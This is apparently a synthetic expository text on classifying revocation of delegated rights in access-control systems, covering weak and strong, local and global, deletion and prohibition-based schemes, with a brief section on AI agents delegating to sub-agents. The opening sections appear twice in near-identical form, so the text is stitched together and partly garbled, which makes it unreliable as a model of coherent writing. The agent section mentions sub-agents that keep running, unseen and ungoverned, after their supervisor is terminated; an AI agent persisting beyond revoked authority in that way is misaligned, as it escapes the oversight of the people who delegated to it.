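# Classifying revocation of delegated authority by propagation, dominance, resilience and grant dependency

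## Grants, delegation chains and the questions a revocation must settle

In computer security, access control determines who may do what with a resource such as a file, a database table or a communication channel. Many systems let someone who holds a right grant it to others, which is called delegation. Revocation is the withdrawal of a right granted earlier. It is simple if the person losing the right received it from only one source and never passed it on. Otherwise, withdrawal can mean several different things, and the system needs a rule, called a revocation scheme, for deciding which grants survive. In 2001 Hagström, Jajodia, Parisi-Presicce and Wijesekera sorted the possible schemes into eight types, and much of the later work starts from their classification.

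### Principals, grants and rooted chains

A principal is anyone or anything that can hold a right, such as a person, a running program or an AI agent. In some systems a right comes with a role, so every payroll clerk may open the payroll file. In others the owner of a resource decides who may use it, which Ambrossio (2017), in *Non-Monotonic Logics for Access Control*, calls ownership-based access control. The 2001 classification deals with ownership-based systems, where the owner is the source of authority for a resource and every valid right over it must derive from the owner.

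A grant is a recorded act by which one principal gives another a right. In *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP*, Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2014) write each record as (i, j, a, o, b₁, b₂), meaning that principal i permits or forbids principal j to perform action a on object o. The yes-or-no mark b₁ separates a permission from a prohibition, and a second such mark, b₂, shows whether j may pass the right on. A prohibition that j could pass on as a right would make no sense, so the format allows only a plain grant, a grant with the right to pass it on, and a prohibition. The prohibition, usually called a negative authorization, makes grants to a principal inactive without erasing them.

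System R, an IBM research database of the 1970s, already had a mark for passing a right on. It had no central administrator in the usual sense; whoever created a table held all rights over it and could share them. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, gave the creator a command for this, GRANT, and the mark was its optional words WITH GRANT OPTION. A user who receives the right to read a table with the option, and the right to insert rows without it, may let others read the table, but the system refuses if the user tries to let others insert rows.

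Rights over different objects, or for different actions on the same object, do not affect each other, so each right can be analyzed separately. A delegation graph shows who gave a single right to whom. Each node is a principal, and each arrow is a grant or a negative authorization.

A grant confers a right only if the grantor had the authority to give it. To hold the right, a principal p must have a rooted chain, which is a sequence p₁, …, pₙ in which p₁ is the source of authority, pₙ is p, and each member after the first has an active grant from the member before it. A grant is active if no negative authorization has disabled it, directly or further up the chain. Every grant except the last must include permission to pass the right on. If the last one includes it too, p may make grants of its own. In *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes*, Aucher, Barker and colleagues let a principal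 use a resource only if the system can find such a chain.

The systems in this literature usually also require the connectivity property, which means that a grant may stay in the record only if its grantor has a rooted chain that entitles the grantor to make it. Most of the difficulty of revocation comes from this condition, because removing one arrow can leave others without support, which the system must then deal with.

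### One revocation in two small graphs

Take an owner, O, and five other principals. Every grant below carries the right to pass it on.

- **Graph 1:** O → A, O → B, A → C, A → D, D → E.
- **Graph 2:** the same five grants, and C → D.

A now revokes the right it gave to D. Does E lose access too? Does C's grant let D keep access? Can C restore D's access later? Could O have revoked D's right directly?

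In Graph 1, D has no rooted chain once A's grant is gone, so D's grant to E cannot stand as it is. The system can delete that grant, in which case E loses the right, or replace it with a new grant from A to E, in which case E keeps it. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, proposed this replacement as an option for databases. They noticed that the record then shows A as the grantor of a right that A never chose to give to E, so they suggest informing A of the grants it inherits or keeping a log of who first made them.

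In Graph 2, D also has a grant from C. If that grant is enough for D to keep access, A's revocation changes nobody's access, because D still has the chain O, A, C, D, and E still has its grant from D. A could object that C has the right only because A gave it, and that C should not be able to keep in place someone A has just removed. C could reply that A gave it the right to pass access on, and so accepted that C would make such decisions. Neither argument seems to me decisive in general, which is a reason to let the revoker choose.

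## Grants, delegation chains and the questions a revocation must settle

In computer security, access control determines who may do what with a resource such as a file, a database table or a communication channel. Many systems let someone who holds a right grant it to others, which is called delegation. Revocation is the withdrawal of a right granted earlier. It is simple when the person losing the right has not passed it on and does not also hold it from someone else. Otherwise, withdrawal can mean several different things, and the system needs a rule, called a revocation scheme, for deciding which grants survive. In 2001, Hagström, Jajodia, Parisi-Presicce and Wijesekera sorted the possible schemes into eight types, and much of the later work on revocation starts from their classification.

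### Principals, grants and rooted chains

A principal is anyone or anything that can hold a right, such as a person, a running program or an AI agent. In some systems a right comes with a role, so that every payroll clerk may open the payroll file. In others the owner of a resource decides who may use it. *Non-Monotonic Logics for Access Control* (Ambrossio, 2017) calls this ownership-based access control. The 2001 classification deals with ownership-based systems, where the owner is the source of authority for the resource and every valid right over it must descend from the owner.

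A grant is a recorded act by which one principal gives another a right. In *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP*, Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2014) write each record as (i, j, a, o, b₁, b₂), where principal i permits or forbids principal j to perform action a on object o. The yes-or-no mark b₁ distinguishes a permission from a prohibition, and a second such mark, b₂, shows whether j may pass the right on. The format excludes a prohibition that carries a right to pass something on, because it would make no sense. Each record is therefore a plain grant, a grant with the right to pass it on, or a prohibition. A prohibition, usually called a negative authorization, makes grants to a principal inactive without erasing them.

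In System R, an IBM research database of the 1970s, there was no central administrator in the usual sense; whoever created a table held all rights over it and could share them with the GRANT command. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes this command and its optional words WITH GRANT OPTION, which allow the recipient to pass the right on. For example, a user who receives the right to read a table with the option, and the right to insert rows without it, can let others read the table but cannot let them insert rows.

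Rights over different objects, or for different actions on the same object, do not affect each other, so we can consider one right at a time. A delegation graph shows who gave that right to whom. Its nodes are principals, and its arrows are grants and negative authorizations.

A grant has effect only if the grantor had the right to make it. The test is whether the recipient has a rooted chain, which for a principal p is a sequence p₁, …, pₙ in which p₁ is the source of authority, pₙ is p, and each member after the first has an active grant from the member before it. A grant is active if no negative authorization has disabled it, directly or further up the chain. Every grant in the chain except the last must include the right to make further grants. If the last one also includes that right, p may make grants of its own. In *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes*, Aucher, Barker and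 colleagues let a principal use a resource only if the system can find such a chain.

The 2001 classification also requires the records to satisfy the connectivity property, which allows a grant to stand only if a rooted chain entitles its grantor to make it. Much of the difficulty of revocation comes from this condition, because removing one arrow can leave others without support, and the system must then deal with them.

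### One revocation in two small graphs

Take an owner, O, and five other principals. Every grant below carries the right to pass it on.

- Graph 1: O → A, O → B, A → C, A → D, D → E.
- Graph 2: the same five grants, and C → D.

A now revokes the right it gave to D. Does E lose access too? Does D keep access through C's grant? Can C restore D's access later? Could O have revoked D's right directly?

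In Graph 1, D has no rooted chain once A's grant is gone, so D's grant to E cannot stand as it is. The system can delete that grant, which removes E's right, or replace it with a new grant from A to E. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997) proposed the replacement as an option in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*. They noted that the record then shows A as the grantor of a right that A never chose to give to E, and suggested informing A of the grants it inherits or keeping a log of who first made them.

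In graph 2, D also has a grant from C. If that grant lets D keep access, A's revocation changes nobody's access, because D still has the chain O, A, C, D and E still has its grant from D. A could object that C has the right only because A gave it, and that C should not be able to preserve access for someone A has just removed. C could reply that A allowed C to pass access on, and so accepted that C would make such decisions.

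A's objection would be much weaker if the extra grant had come from B. B is an independent grantor with respect to A because B has the chain O, B, which does not pass through A. C is not independent of A, since C's only chain is O, A, C. Independence is always relative to the revoker. Neither B nor C is independent of O, for example.

Griffiths and Wade do not quite settle this case. They define revocation so that the system ends in the state it would have reached if the revoked grant had never occurred. Without A's grant to D, Graph 2 still contains C's grant, so D keeps the right. But they also describe the correct procedure as tracing D's chains back to the table's creator and removing the right if every chain passes through the revoker. The one remaining chain in Graph 2 passes through A, so D loses the right by this test. Their printed algorithm follows the definition, cancelling A's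 grant to D and leaving C's in place.

They traced chains for a different reason, to handle circular grants. Suppose that in Graph 1 E had granted the right back to D. After A's revocation, D would still hold a grant from E, and E one from D. A rule that let D keep the right whenever anyone else had granted it would leave both with access, although neither has a rooted chain any longer. System R avoided this by timestamping each grant and keeping a grant only if the grantor had received an earlier one to support it. D's grant to E is older than E's grant to D, so it loses its support and is revoked, and E's grant to D is then revoked too. As a side effect, E keeps its access in Graph 2 only if C's grant to D came before D's grant to E.

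If the system merely erases A's grant in Graph 1 to revoke D's right, C can make a new grant to D the next day, giving D a chain that runs through A itself. Bertino and colleagues observe that where several users administer the same object, one of them may grant a right by mistake to someone who should not have it, because the absence of a grant does not prevent a later one. Their remedy is to record a negative authorization against D. At least in their system, where a prohibition outranks every permission except the owner's, this blocks grants to D until someone lifts it.

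### Revoking a right and denying it in advance

A negative authorization does not require that D ever had the right. A could have recorded one against D on the first day, before any grant to D, and C's grant would then have had no effect. In *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, Cramer and Casini distinguish revocation, which removes rights that a principal already has, from denial, which can come before the principal has them and stops others from effectively granting them.

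Ambrossio gives an example in which one person grants access and another can deny it. A professor controls a resource that a doctoral student needs. The professor wants the student to have access unless a postdoc who supervises the student denies it, for instance because the student misuses the resource. The postdoc may never do so, but a denial would override the professor's permission. In any system with denials, therefore, adding a grant to the record does not guarantee that anybody gains access.

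Since the same record serves both purposes, the papers on this classification generally use "revocation" for both. The distinction still matters because erasure can only remove an existing grant, so someone who wants to keep a principal out from the start has to use a prohibition.

### Who may act, and for what reason

In System R, O could not have revoked D directly. Griffiths and Wade allow users to withdraw only the grants they made themselves, so the system has to store who made each grant. In Graph 1, O can remove D only by revoking A, which also removes C and E. O would then have to grant the right again to whichever of A, C and E should have kept it. O could instead ask A to act, but A may be unwilling or unreachable. It may seem odd that an owner with full power over a resource needs an intermediary, and later writers on role-based delegation treated who may revoke as a separate choice,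 called grant dependency.

What should happen to D and E depends on why A is revoking. Cramer and Casini contrast an employee who moves to another position in the company with a user who has abused a right and lost the grantor's trust. If D has only changed position, D's earlier decisions were presumably sound, and E should keep its access. Bertino and colleagues describe what happens when the system ignores the reason for a revocation. When an employee is promoted, the system deletes every grant the employee made and every grant by others that depended on those, so someone must issue them all again. Application programs that relied on the deleted grants also become invalid.

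If D has abused the right, D's choice of E is also suspect, and it is sensible to remove both. But distrust of D does not settle whether C's grant to D in Graph 2 should stand. Aucher and colleagues discuss a revoker who no longer trusts D or anyone D trusted, but who lets other grantors judge D for themselves. This revoker would leave C's grant in place. A revoker who wants D removed regardless of C's view must override C's existing grant and block any later grant from C to D. D's change of post is a reason to let E keep the right, but it leaves open whether D still needs the right in the new job and whether C should be free to decide that.

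### From databases to AI agents

The 2001 classification generalized schemes built for database systems from the 1970s to the 1990s, including those of Griffiths and Wade and of Bertino and colleagues. It turned the questions about E, about C's existing grant and about C's future grants into three choices with two options each, which gives the eight schemes. Cramer and Casini remark that its design decisions were taken from the database schemes, often without full justification.

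The same questions arise with AI agents because agents now hand authority to other agents. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as a contractual relation between a human and an agent, and the agent may pass parts of its authority to another agent. If O in Graph 1 is the human and the rest are agents, the question about E is whether a sub-agent stops when the agent that launched it loses its authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the failure in which someone terminates a supervisor agent but the sub-agents it launched keep running, invisible and ungoverned.

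Where workflows share agents, removing everything below the terminated agent would remove too much. In *VERA* (2026), a proposal for withdrawing single delegations between agents, a shared specialist should survive if another workflow still delegates to it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, consider a remote worker with authority from two sources, one of which withdraws. Deleting the worker would destroy work that the other source still authorizes. Leaving it untouched could let it use the remaining authority to finish jobs for the source that withdrew.

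## The 2001 classification and its four schemes of deletion

In *Revocations*, Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001) let the revoker make each of the three choices separately, which gives eight schemes. Four delete grants, and the other four follow the same pattern but use prohibitions instead.

Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues describe the original definitions as only semi-formal in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*. Later authors made them exact in different ways. In 2011 Aucher and colleagues turned each scheme into a short program. The 2014 paper by Cramer and colleagues gives numbered steps, along with rules that a computer can execute. Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum (2019) extended those rules to grants of different strengths in *Technical report of “The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation”*. Some of the differences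 between these versions affect who keeps access.

### The three choices

Suppose principal i revokes a right it gave to principal j. In the 2014 restatement by Cramer and colleagues, propagation is the choice between a local revocation, which affects only j, and a global one, which also affects the principals j authorized in turn.

Dominance matters when j also has the right from someone other than i. A weak revocation keeps those other grants, while a strong revocation removes the ones whose grantors depend on i and keeps the rest. Some later papers use "strong" more broadly than the 2001 classification does, for a revocation that overrides every other grantor, including those independent of i.

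Resilience determines whether a revocation's effect lasts. A delete erases the grant, and another principal can then grant the same right. A negative revocation issues a prohibition. In Cramer and Casini's restatement, this prohibition overrules later grants until someone revokes the prohibition.

Each scheme's name lists the three choices in the order dominance, propagation, resilience. A strong local delete, for example, removes the dependent grants to j, lets the principals that j authorized keep their permissions, and adds no prohibition.

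### Which grantors are independent

A strong revocation by i leaves a grant made by k in place if k is independent of i, which means that k has a rooted chain that does not include i. In Graph 2, C is not independent of A, but a single extra grant from O to C would make it independent, even with A's grant to C still in the record. It makes no difference who first gave C the right.

No grantor is independent of the owner, so a strong revocation by O overrides everybody else's grants to the target.

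The 2001 definition of independence accepted any chain of grants that avoids i, even one that a prohibition had made ineffective, as Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues point out. If O had issued a prohibition against B, the chain O, B would no longer give B any right, yet B would still count as independent of A. Aucher and colleagues fixed this by requiring that no link in the chain carry a prohibition. The two definitions are equivalent when the record contains no prohibitions, as in Graphs 1 and 2.

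### Local deletion and the change of grantor

Aucher and colleagues first state each scheme as a set of conditions that must hold afterwards. For a weak local delete of A's grant to D, the conditions are:

- A no longer grants D the right.
- Grants to D from anyone else are intact.
- Everyone except D has the same rights as before, although the principals directly below D may have a new grantor.

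Their program first erases A's grant to D, then goes through each principal k to whom D granted the right. If D still has a rooted chain, D's grants stand and the program changes nothing more. If D has no chain left, the program erases D's grant to k. If k then has no chain by another route, the program issues a new grant from A to k.

In Graph 1, D has no chain after the first erasure, so D's grant to E is deleted too. E has no other chain, so A becomes E's grantor, and E's chain changes from O, A, D, E to O, A, E. This repair is always possible because A had the authority to make the grant to D. It needs to go only one level down. If E had passed the right on to another principal, that grant could stand, because E would still be entitled to make it.

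Bertino and colleagues had proposed this replacement for use in databases. In a system where only the grantor may revoke a grant, the repair also transfers the power to revoke E's right from D to A.

The numbered steps of Cramer and colleagues in 2014 differ from the 2011 program only in issuing a new grant from A for every grant of D's that they erase, whether or not the recipient needs it. Suppose that in Graph 1 B had also granted the right to E. The 2011 program would issue no new grant to E, because E has the chain O, B, E, and E would lose access if B later withdrew its grant. Under the 2014 steps, E would have grants from both A and B and would keep access after B's withdrawal, just as it would have if A had never revoked D's right. The 2014 version protects E better but makes A answerable for more grants.

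A weak local delete is suitable when an employee moves to another position and A is willing to let C decide whether the employee keeps the right.

For a strong local delete, only the condition about other grants to D changes. Grants from independent grantors must still be intact, but grants from those who depend on A need not be. The program erases A's grant to D, then erases the grant to D from any remaining grantor who has no chain that avoids A. It then makes the same repair as before. In Graph 2, it removes C's grant to D along with A's. This leaves D without a chain, and A takes over as E's grantor, as in Graph 1.

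A strong local delete would suit an employee who moves from payroll to a job in which they must not see payroll data. The employee's earlier grants to payroll clerks were sound and should remain in force. But the employee should not keep access through a grant from a colleague who received the right from the same manager.

### Global deletion

After a weak global delete, A no longer grants D the right, but grants to D from anyone else remain, as in the weak local case. Principals below D may lose the right, depending on whether others have also granted it to them. Aucher and colleagues' program erases A's grant to D and then visits every principal reachable from D through grants. At each one, it erases every incoming grant whose grantor has no rooted chain, and nobody takes over as grantor. In Graph 1, the program reaches E and erases D's grant to E because D has no rooted chain.

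The deletion spreads only to grants that have lost their support, although the name may suggest that everyone below D loses the right. If B had also granted the right to E in Graph 1, E would keep access through the chain O, B, E. In Graph 2 the deletion does not spread at all, because C's grant still gives D a chain. System R's revocation works in much the same way, but it uses timestamps to decide which grants still have support.

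This scheme suits a revoker who distrusts D but lets other grantors judge D for themselves. The result in Graph 2 is awkward, though, because C's trust in D preserves E's access as well as D's, even though only D chose E.

A strong global delete overrides D's dependent grantors and spreads downwards. The program erases A's grant to D, then the grants to D from anyone whose chains all pass through A, and then cleans up below D as in the weak global case. In Graph 2 it removes the grants from A to D, C to D and D to E. A could reasonably choose this after an abuse of the right, if A did not want C's grant to let D keep the right.

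### The four deletions on both graphs

In each case A revokes the right it gave to D. The grants O → A, O → B and A → C always survive, so the table lists only the other grants that remain.

| Scheme | Graph 1: other grants left | Graph 1: who loses access | Graph 2: other grants left | Graph 2: who loses access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak local delete | A → E | D | C → D, D → E | nobody |
| Strong local delete | A → E | D | A → E | D |
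| Weak global delete | none | D and E | C → D, D → E | nobody |
| Strong global delete | none | D and E | none | D and E |

In Graph 1, dominance makes no difference because D has no other grant to override. In Graph 2, propagation makes no difference to a weak deletion because D keeps its chain, so nothing below D is affected. To remove D's right without a strong deletion, A would have to either persuade C to withdraw its grant or revoke C's right as well.

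Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum put their rules into IDP, a general-purpose logic solver. A revoker can then describe the desired outcome, and the solver finds all the actions that produce it. If A wants to remove D and leave E alone, either local deletion works in Graph 1, but only the strong local one works in Graph 2. The revoker can also look for the action that achieves the aim with the fewest changes to people's permissions.

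If Graph 2 also has a grant from B to D, a strong deletion by A still removes the grants from A and C, but B's grant stands because the chain O, B avoids A. D then has the chain O, B, D, and its grant to E needs no repair. All four deletions leave both D and E with access.

The strong schemes leave B's grant in place because A may have a claim to overrule C, but not B, whose authority comes directly from the owner. If A could override B as well, any principal that had once granted D the right could veto a decision that the owner had entrusted to someone else. As a result, A cannot remove D by any of the four deletions, however good its reasons, unless it convinces B or the owner steps in.

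### How far a strong global delete reaches

The versions of the classification differ on what a strong global delete does below its target, D. Aucher and colleagues state conditions for it that cover grants to D and to anyone below D. Grants from independent grantors survive, and the others shrink to what their grantors could justify by a route that avoids the revoker. But Aucher and colleagues' program tests only D's own grantors for independence, and further down it erases only grants that have lost all support.

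The executable rules of Cramer and colleagues from 2014 do carry the test downwards. Whenever a principal loses a grant in a strong global delete, the rules also delete every other grant to that principal from anyone who depends on the revoker. (Their numbered steps, read literally, start this only when a principal loses the right to delegate. In Graph 2 D would still have that right through C after the first deletion, so C's grant would survive. The executable rules give the result in the table.)

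The difference is large when the owner revokes. If O revokes A's right by a strong global delete in Graph 2 with the extra grant from B to D, A loses its right, so A's grants to C and D must be deleted, along with C's grant to D. The 2011 program deletes nothing else. The chain O, B still supports B's grant to D, so D and E keep their access.

Under the 2014 rules, D has now lost a grant, so the test applies to the other grants it holds. B, like everyone, depends on O, so the rules delete B's grant to D, and then D's grant to E. The owner was acting against A, but D and E have lost access that B was entitled to give them. B keeps the right and could grant it to D again.

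Cramer and colleagues wrote the rules this way to follow the earlier definitions, but they doubted that a real system should work like this. They saw no reason why a principal with a chain that avoids the distrusted principal should lose its rights merely because it also had another chain. They preferred a version that overrides dependent grantors only at the target, which gives the same result as the 2011 program on this example. Overriding them beyond the target also causes a timing fault, which Cramer and Casini describe.

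Their doubt seems justified where B knew what it was doing. The wider rule would be easier to defend if O suspected that A had chosen D for a bad purpose and that B had simply followed A's lead, but the record of grants doesn't show why B made its grant.

### Grants of different strength

So far every grant has carried the right to pass access on, and a revocation has either removed a right or left it alone. The 2001 format makes finer distinctions. As Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum describe it, a grant of access can also carry the right to make further grants, the right to issue prohibitions, both, or neither. A principal with both rights may issue any grant or prohibition. One with only the right to make grants may pass on access, with or without the right to grant it further. One with only the right to prohibit may issue only prohibitions.

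The table in the 2001 paper also allows principals to grant plain access when they have only the right to prohibit. Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum treat this as a mistake because it contradicts the 2001 paper's explanation of what the two rights mean.

With these finer grants, a revocation can reduce a principal's rights without removing them all. Suppose every grant in Graph 2 carries both rights, except that C gave D only the right to make grants. When A makes a weak deletion, D keeps access but can no longer issue prohibitions. D's grant to E now contains more than D can give. The rule is to replace it with the strongest grant that is weaker than the old one and that D can still make. Here, that is a grant of access with the right to make further grants.

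After a weak global delete, E keeps only that lesser grant. After a weak local delete, A also gives E a new grant with both rights, so E loses nothing. The two weak schemes can therefore have different effects on Graph 2, even though neither takes away anyone's access.

### What the 2011 logic proves

Aucher and colleagues write their programs in an extended form of propositional logic, the logic of true-or-false statements combined with "and", "or" and "not". The basic statements describe the record, for example that a certificate exists by which A gives D access. The operation +p makes the statement p true, and −p makes it false. A revocation program is a sequence of these operations with tests in between, and the formula [π]φ means that φ holds after the program π has run.

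Let p stand for A's grant to D, and q for C's grant to D. The formula [−p](p ∨ q) means that after A's grant is erased, D still has a grant from A or from C. The erasure makes p false and leaves q unchanged, so the formula is equivalent to q. Aucher and colleagues show that similar steps turn any formula about the effect of a program into a propositional formula about the record before the program runs. An administrator could therefore find out, before revoking anything, who would lose access. Aucher and colleagues also wrote a translator that passes such questions to SPASS, an automated theorem prover.

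Their main result about revocation is that each of the programs leaves a record with the connectivity property, so every surviving grant has support. This matters because an unsupported grant, though unusable for the moment, takes effect again as soon as its grantor regains the right, without anyone deciding that it should.

Aucher and colleagues print the theorem without a proof, and it does not quite hold for the programs as printed. A counterexample adds a principal F and a grant from E to F to Graph 1, then has A carry out a weak global delete against D. If the program visits E before F, it erases D's grant to E and then checks whether F is still reachable from D. It is not, so the program skips F and leaves E's grant to F in the record, although E has no chain. If C later granted the right to E, F would regain access too. Listing everyone below D before erasing anything would fix this.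 The strong global program has a similar weakness, since it may clean up below D before it has removed C's grant.

The weak local program has a flaw in its repair step. It restores E's access first, then restores E's right to make further grants only if E still lacks a chain. By then A's new grant has given E a chain, so the program never restores that right, and as a result F would lose access in a revocation that was supposed to affect only D. Making both checks before issuing the new grant solves this.

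The formula for a rooted chain also omits the owner, who has no incoming grant and therefore no chain as the formula defines it. Taken literally, the formula would let a strong deletion by A erase a grant that O had made directly to D. The intended meaning is clear enough, and one extra clause would count the owner as connected. None of these slips is a fault in the classification itself, but a working system that copied the programs would contain them.

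There is separate evidence that the schemes can preserve connectivity. Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum wanted to prove this for their own rules, but the rules were too complex for an automated theorem prover, so they had IDP search for a record that loses the property after some action. None exists in systems of up to eight principals. They acknowledge that eight is a small number, but argue that design errors tend to show up in small systems. The example with F supports this, since it needs only O, A, D, E and F. However, their check does not cover the 2001 programs, which they found to depart from the 2001 classification in several respects.

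Aucher and colleagues also extend the logic so that revocation can depend on whom the revoker trusts. If A still trusts D but wants to withdraw the right, their program removes C's grant to D only if C depends on A and A distrusts C. When D loses its last chain, A replaces D as grantor only for the grantees A trusts. If D had authorized E and F, and A trusted only E, E would keep its access and F would lose it. Neither a local nor a global deletion can do this in one step. However, A must have an opinion of E and F, and A may never have heard of them if D chose them without telling anyone.

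## Revoking by prohibition instead of erasure

The four negative schemes leave the revoked grant in the record and add a negative authorization from the revoker to the target. Aucher and colleagues say that each has the same outcome as the matching deletion, except that the earlier state is easier to restore.

According to the 2019 report by Cramer and colleagues, the 2001 paper gives two reasons for using prohibitions. A prohibition can make a revocation last, or it can suspend a right without erasing the record of who authorized whom. A scheme can serve one purpose and fail at the other, which has led to a dispute about the weak negative schemes.

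### What enters the record and what returns

Suppose A uses the weak global negative against D in Graph 1. The system records a prohibition from A to D, which makes A's grant to D inactive. D then has no active chain from the owner, so D's grant to E also becomes inactive, though nobody has issued a prohibition against E.

All the grants remain in the record, so the connectivity property still holds, but it no longer guarantees that active grants have support. The 2019 report therefore states a second condition, the active-connectivity property, which requires the grantor of every active grant to have a chain of active grants. The 2001 paper does not mention this condition, although its schemes preserve it.

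A can restore D's right by deleting the prohibition, and both grants then take effect again. After a weak global delete, A would have to grant the right to D again, and D would have to grant it to E again.

Like the weak local delete, a weak local negative issues a replacement grant from A to E. This grant should disappear when A lifts the prohibition. Otherwise E would hold the right from both A and D, and D could no longer revoke E's right by withdrawing its own grant. In 2014 Cramer and colleagues proposed labelling each replacement grant with the prohibition that caused it, so that the system can delete them together. They say that the weak global negative needs no such cleanup, which is true as long as all grants have the same strength. With the finer grants of the 2019 report, D may keep a lesser right that still supports a weaker grant to E. A weak global negative can then issue replacements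 too, and these would also need labels.

Lifting a prohibition can also reverse a decision A made while it was in force. Suppose A suspends D with a weak local negative, then finds E unsuitable and deletes the replacement grant. E loses access, but D's old grant to E is still in the record. When A lifts the prohibition against D, that grant takes effect again and E regains access. To keep E out, A would also need a strong negative revocation against E, which would cover D's grant because D depends on A.

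### C grants the right again

Suppose A revokes D's right in Graph 2 with a strong global scheme, and C grants D the right the next day. If A used the strong global delete, C's new grant restores D's access, but E stays without access until someone grants it the right again. If A used the strong global negative, C's earlier grant is still in the record but inactive, and repeating it changes nothing. D and E both stay without access until A lifts the prohibition.

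The strong scheme has to disable C's grant as well as A's, and it has been defined in two ways. In the 2001 definition, as Cramer and colleagues restated it in 2016, a prohibition from A to D disables every grant to D whose grantor is not independent of A. The 2011 version by Aucher and colleagues issues an extra prohibition against D in the name of every principal who is not independent of A, so the record contains a prohibition from C to D that C never decided to issue.

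Both accounts give the same result in Graph 2, but their results can differ later. If O then grants the right to C directly, C becomes independent of A. Under the 2001 rule, C's grant to D takes effect and D regains access. Under the 2011 version, the prohibition in C's name remains, so D still has no access. The 2001 result fits the principle that A has no authority over an independent grantor, but it could surprise A, because O's grant to C may have had nothing to do with D. The 2011 version needs a rule that C may not lift the prohibition issued in its name, since otherwise C could undo A's revocation at any time.

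### When a grant and a prohibition conflict

If D has a grant from one principal and a prohibition from another, the system needs a rule for which of them counts. The 2016 paper by Cramer and colleagues lists several, which it takes from Ruan and Varadharajan:

- Negative first: a prohibition against D overrides every grant to D.
- Positive first: a prohibition from A disables only A's own grant to D.
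- Predecessor first: a prohibition from A overrides grants to D from anyone who received the right from A, directly or through others.
- Newest first: a later record overrides an earlier one.

(A fifth rule marks each record as strong or weak and lets the strong ones win. These labels have nothing to do with dominance.)

In Graph 2, with an extra grant from B to D added, A issues a single prohibition against D. B and C then each grant the right to D again. The table shows which grants have effect.

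| Rule | C's earlier grant | B's earlier grant | C's later grant | B's later grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative first | no | no | no | no |
| Positive first | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Predecessor first | no | yes | no | yes |
| Newest first | no | no | yes | yes |

Under a newest-first rule, no prohibition is resilient, because any later grant overrides it. A can override B's grant with a prohibition, but only until B repeats the grant.

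The predecessor rule can conflict with strong revocation unless the system applies it to each chain of grants separately. Suppose C also had a grant from O. C would then be independent of A, so a strong revocation by A should leave C's grant to D in place. But A would still be one of C's predecessors, so on a literal reading of the rule, A's prohibition would override that grant. If the system applies the rule to each chain separately, A's prohibition blocks the chain O, A, C, D and leaves O, C, D open. This reading also matters when several prohibitions act together.

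### How the rule changes the meaning of "strong"

The 2001 paper doesn't choose between letting grants win (positive first) and letting prohibitions win (negative first), and considers its schemes under both rules. Under positive first, weak and strong negative revocations have the intended difference in dominance.

Under negative first, weak and strong negative revocations have the same effect. Even a weak one by A now overrides C and B, and so does a strong one, although its definition spares independent grantors. Cramer and Casini count only four distinct schemes in a negative-first system, all of which override every grantor. However, only the negative schemes merge. A deletion puts no prohibition in the record, so weak and strong deletions should still differ on Graph 2, which would leave six schemes.

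Positive first has the opposite drawback. The 2019 report says that prohibitions then have no lasting effect and are useful only for removing rights temporarily. This holds for a single prohibition, as the table shows. However, a strong negative revocation that adds a prohibition in C's name blocks C's later grants, so it is resilient against everyone who depends on A.

Aucher and colleagues' formula for a rooted chain checks only whether the grantor of each link has also issued a prohibition on that link, although they state that prohibitions dominate grants in their model. A prohibition from A to D therefore leaves C's grant to D in force, a rule the later papers call positive first. This is also why Aucher and colleagues' strong scheme needs extra prohibitions, which would be redundant if A's prohibition overrode everyone's grants.

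### Three values of dominance

In the 2001 design, the system's builder picks the conflict rule once, and that rule changes the effect of every revoker's choice. A cannot override B in a positive-first system, while in a negative-first system A cannot issue a prohibition that overrides C but not B.

*A Logic of Trust for Reasoning about Delegation and Revocation* (Cramer, Ambrossio and Van Hertum, 2015) made the conflict rule part of the dominance choice, which then has three values. The first two are the weak and strong revocations of 2001, and the third overrides every grantor. The names are easy to confuse because Cramer and colleagues call the second value "predecessor-takes-precedence" and use "strong" only for the third, which corresponds to "strong over all grantors".

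Three values let A respect B's judgment in one revocation and let someone with wider powers override B in another. To keep A from vetoing grants that the owner, O, entrusted to B, Cramer and Casini make the power to override everyone a separate permission, alongside access and the right to delegate. The right to delegate is enough for the two lesser values, but A can override B only if O has given A the override permission, directly or through others whom O allowed to pass it on. In Ambrossio's example of the doctoral student, the supervising postdoc would need this permission, because the professor's authority over the resource does not come from the postdoc.

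The third value can make prohibitions circular. Suppose O gives both A and B the power to override everyone, and each then issues a prohibition that takes this power away from the other. If A's prohibition is in force, B has lost the power, so B's prohibition fails and A's stands. By the same reasoning, B's could stand and A's fail, and the record gives no basis for choosing between the two outcomes.

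*Distributed Autoepistemic Logic* (2023), which applies a logic of several agents' knowledge to access control, traces the difficulty to the strong global negative under negative first. The 2001 paper does not explain in detail how that combination should work. One solution is to forbid any record that contains a circle of grants and prohibitions with at least one prohibition. Cramer and Casini instead allow such records and treat anything undecided as inactive, so the principals caught in the circle have no access until someone resolves it. This default is safer for the resource, but it lets two quarrelling administrators disable each other.

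### Can a weak revocation be resilient?

Cramer and Casini conclude that a weak resilient revocation is a contradiction, because a resilient revocation must stay in effect despite later grants, while a weak one does not override other grantors' decisions.

Graph 1 shows the conflict. A issues a weak negative revocation against D, who loses access, and C then grants the right to D. If the prohibition blocks C's grant, A has overridden another grantor and the revocation was not weak. If C's grant takes effect, as it does under positive first, D regains access and the revocation was not resilient. A's prohibition can then block only later grants from A itself, which A could simply decide not to make.

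The 2001 paper defends weak negatives on a different ground, that they can suspend access temporarily. This defence has some force, because lifting the prohibition in Graph 1 restores both D's and E's access without a new grant from D. But it concerns how much of the record survives, whereas resilience concerns the effect on later grants, and a system can preserve the record without providing resilience.

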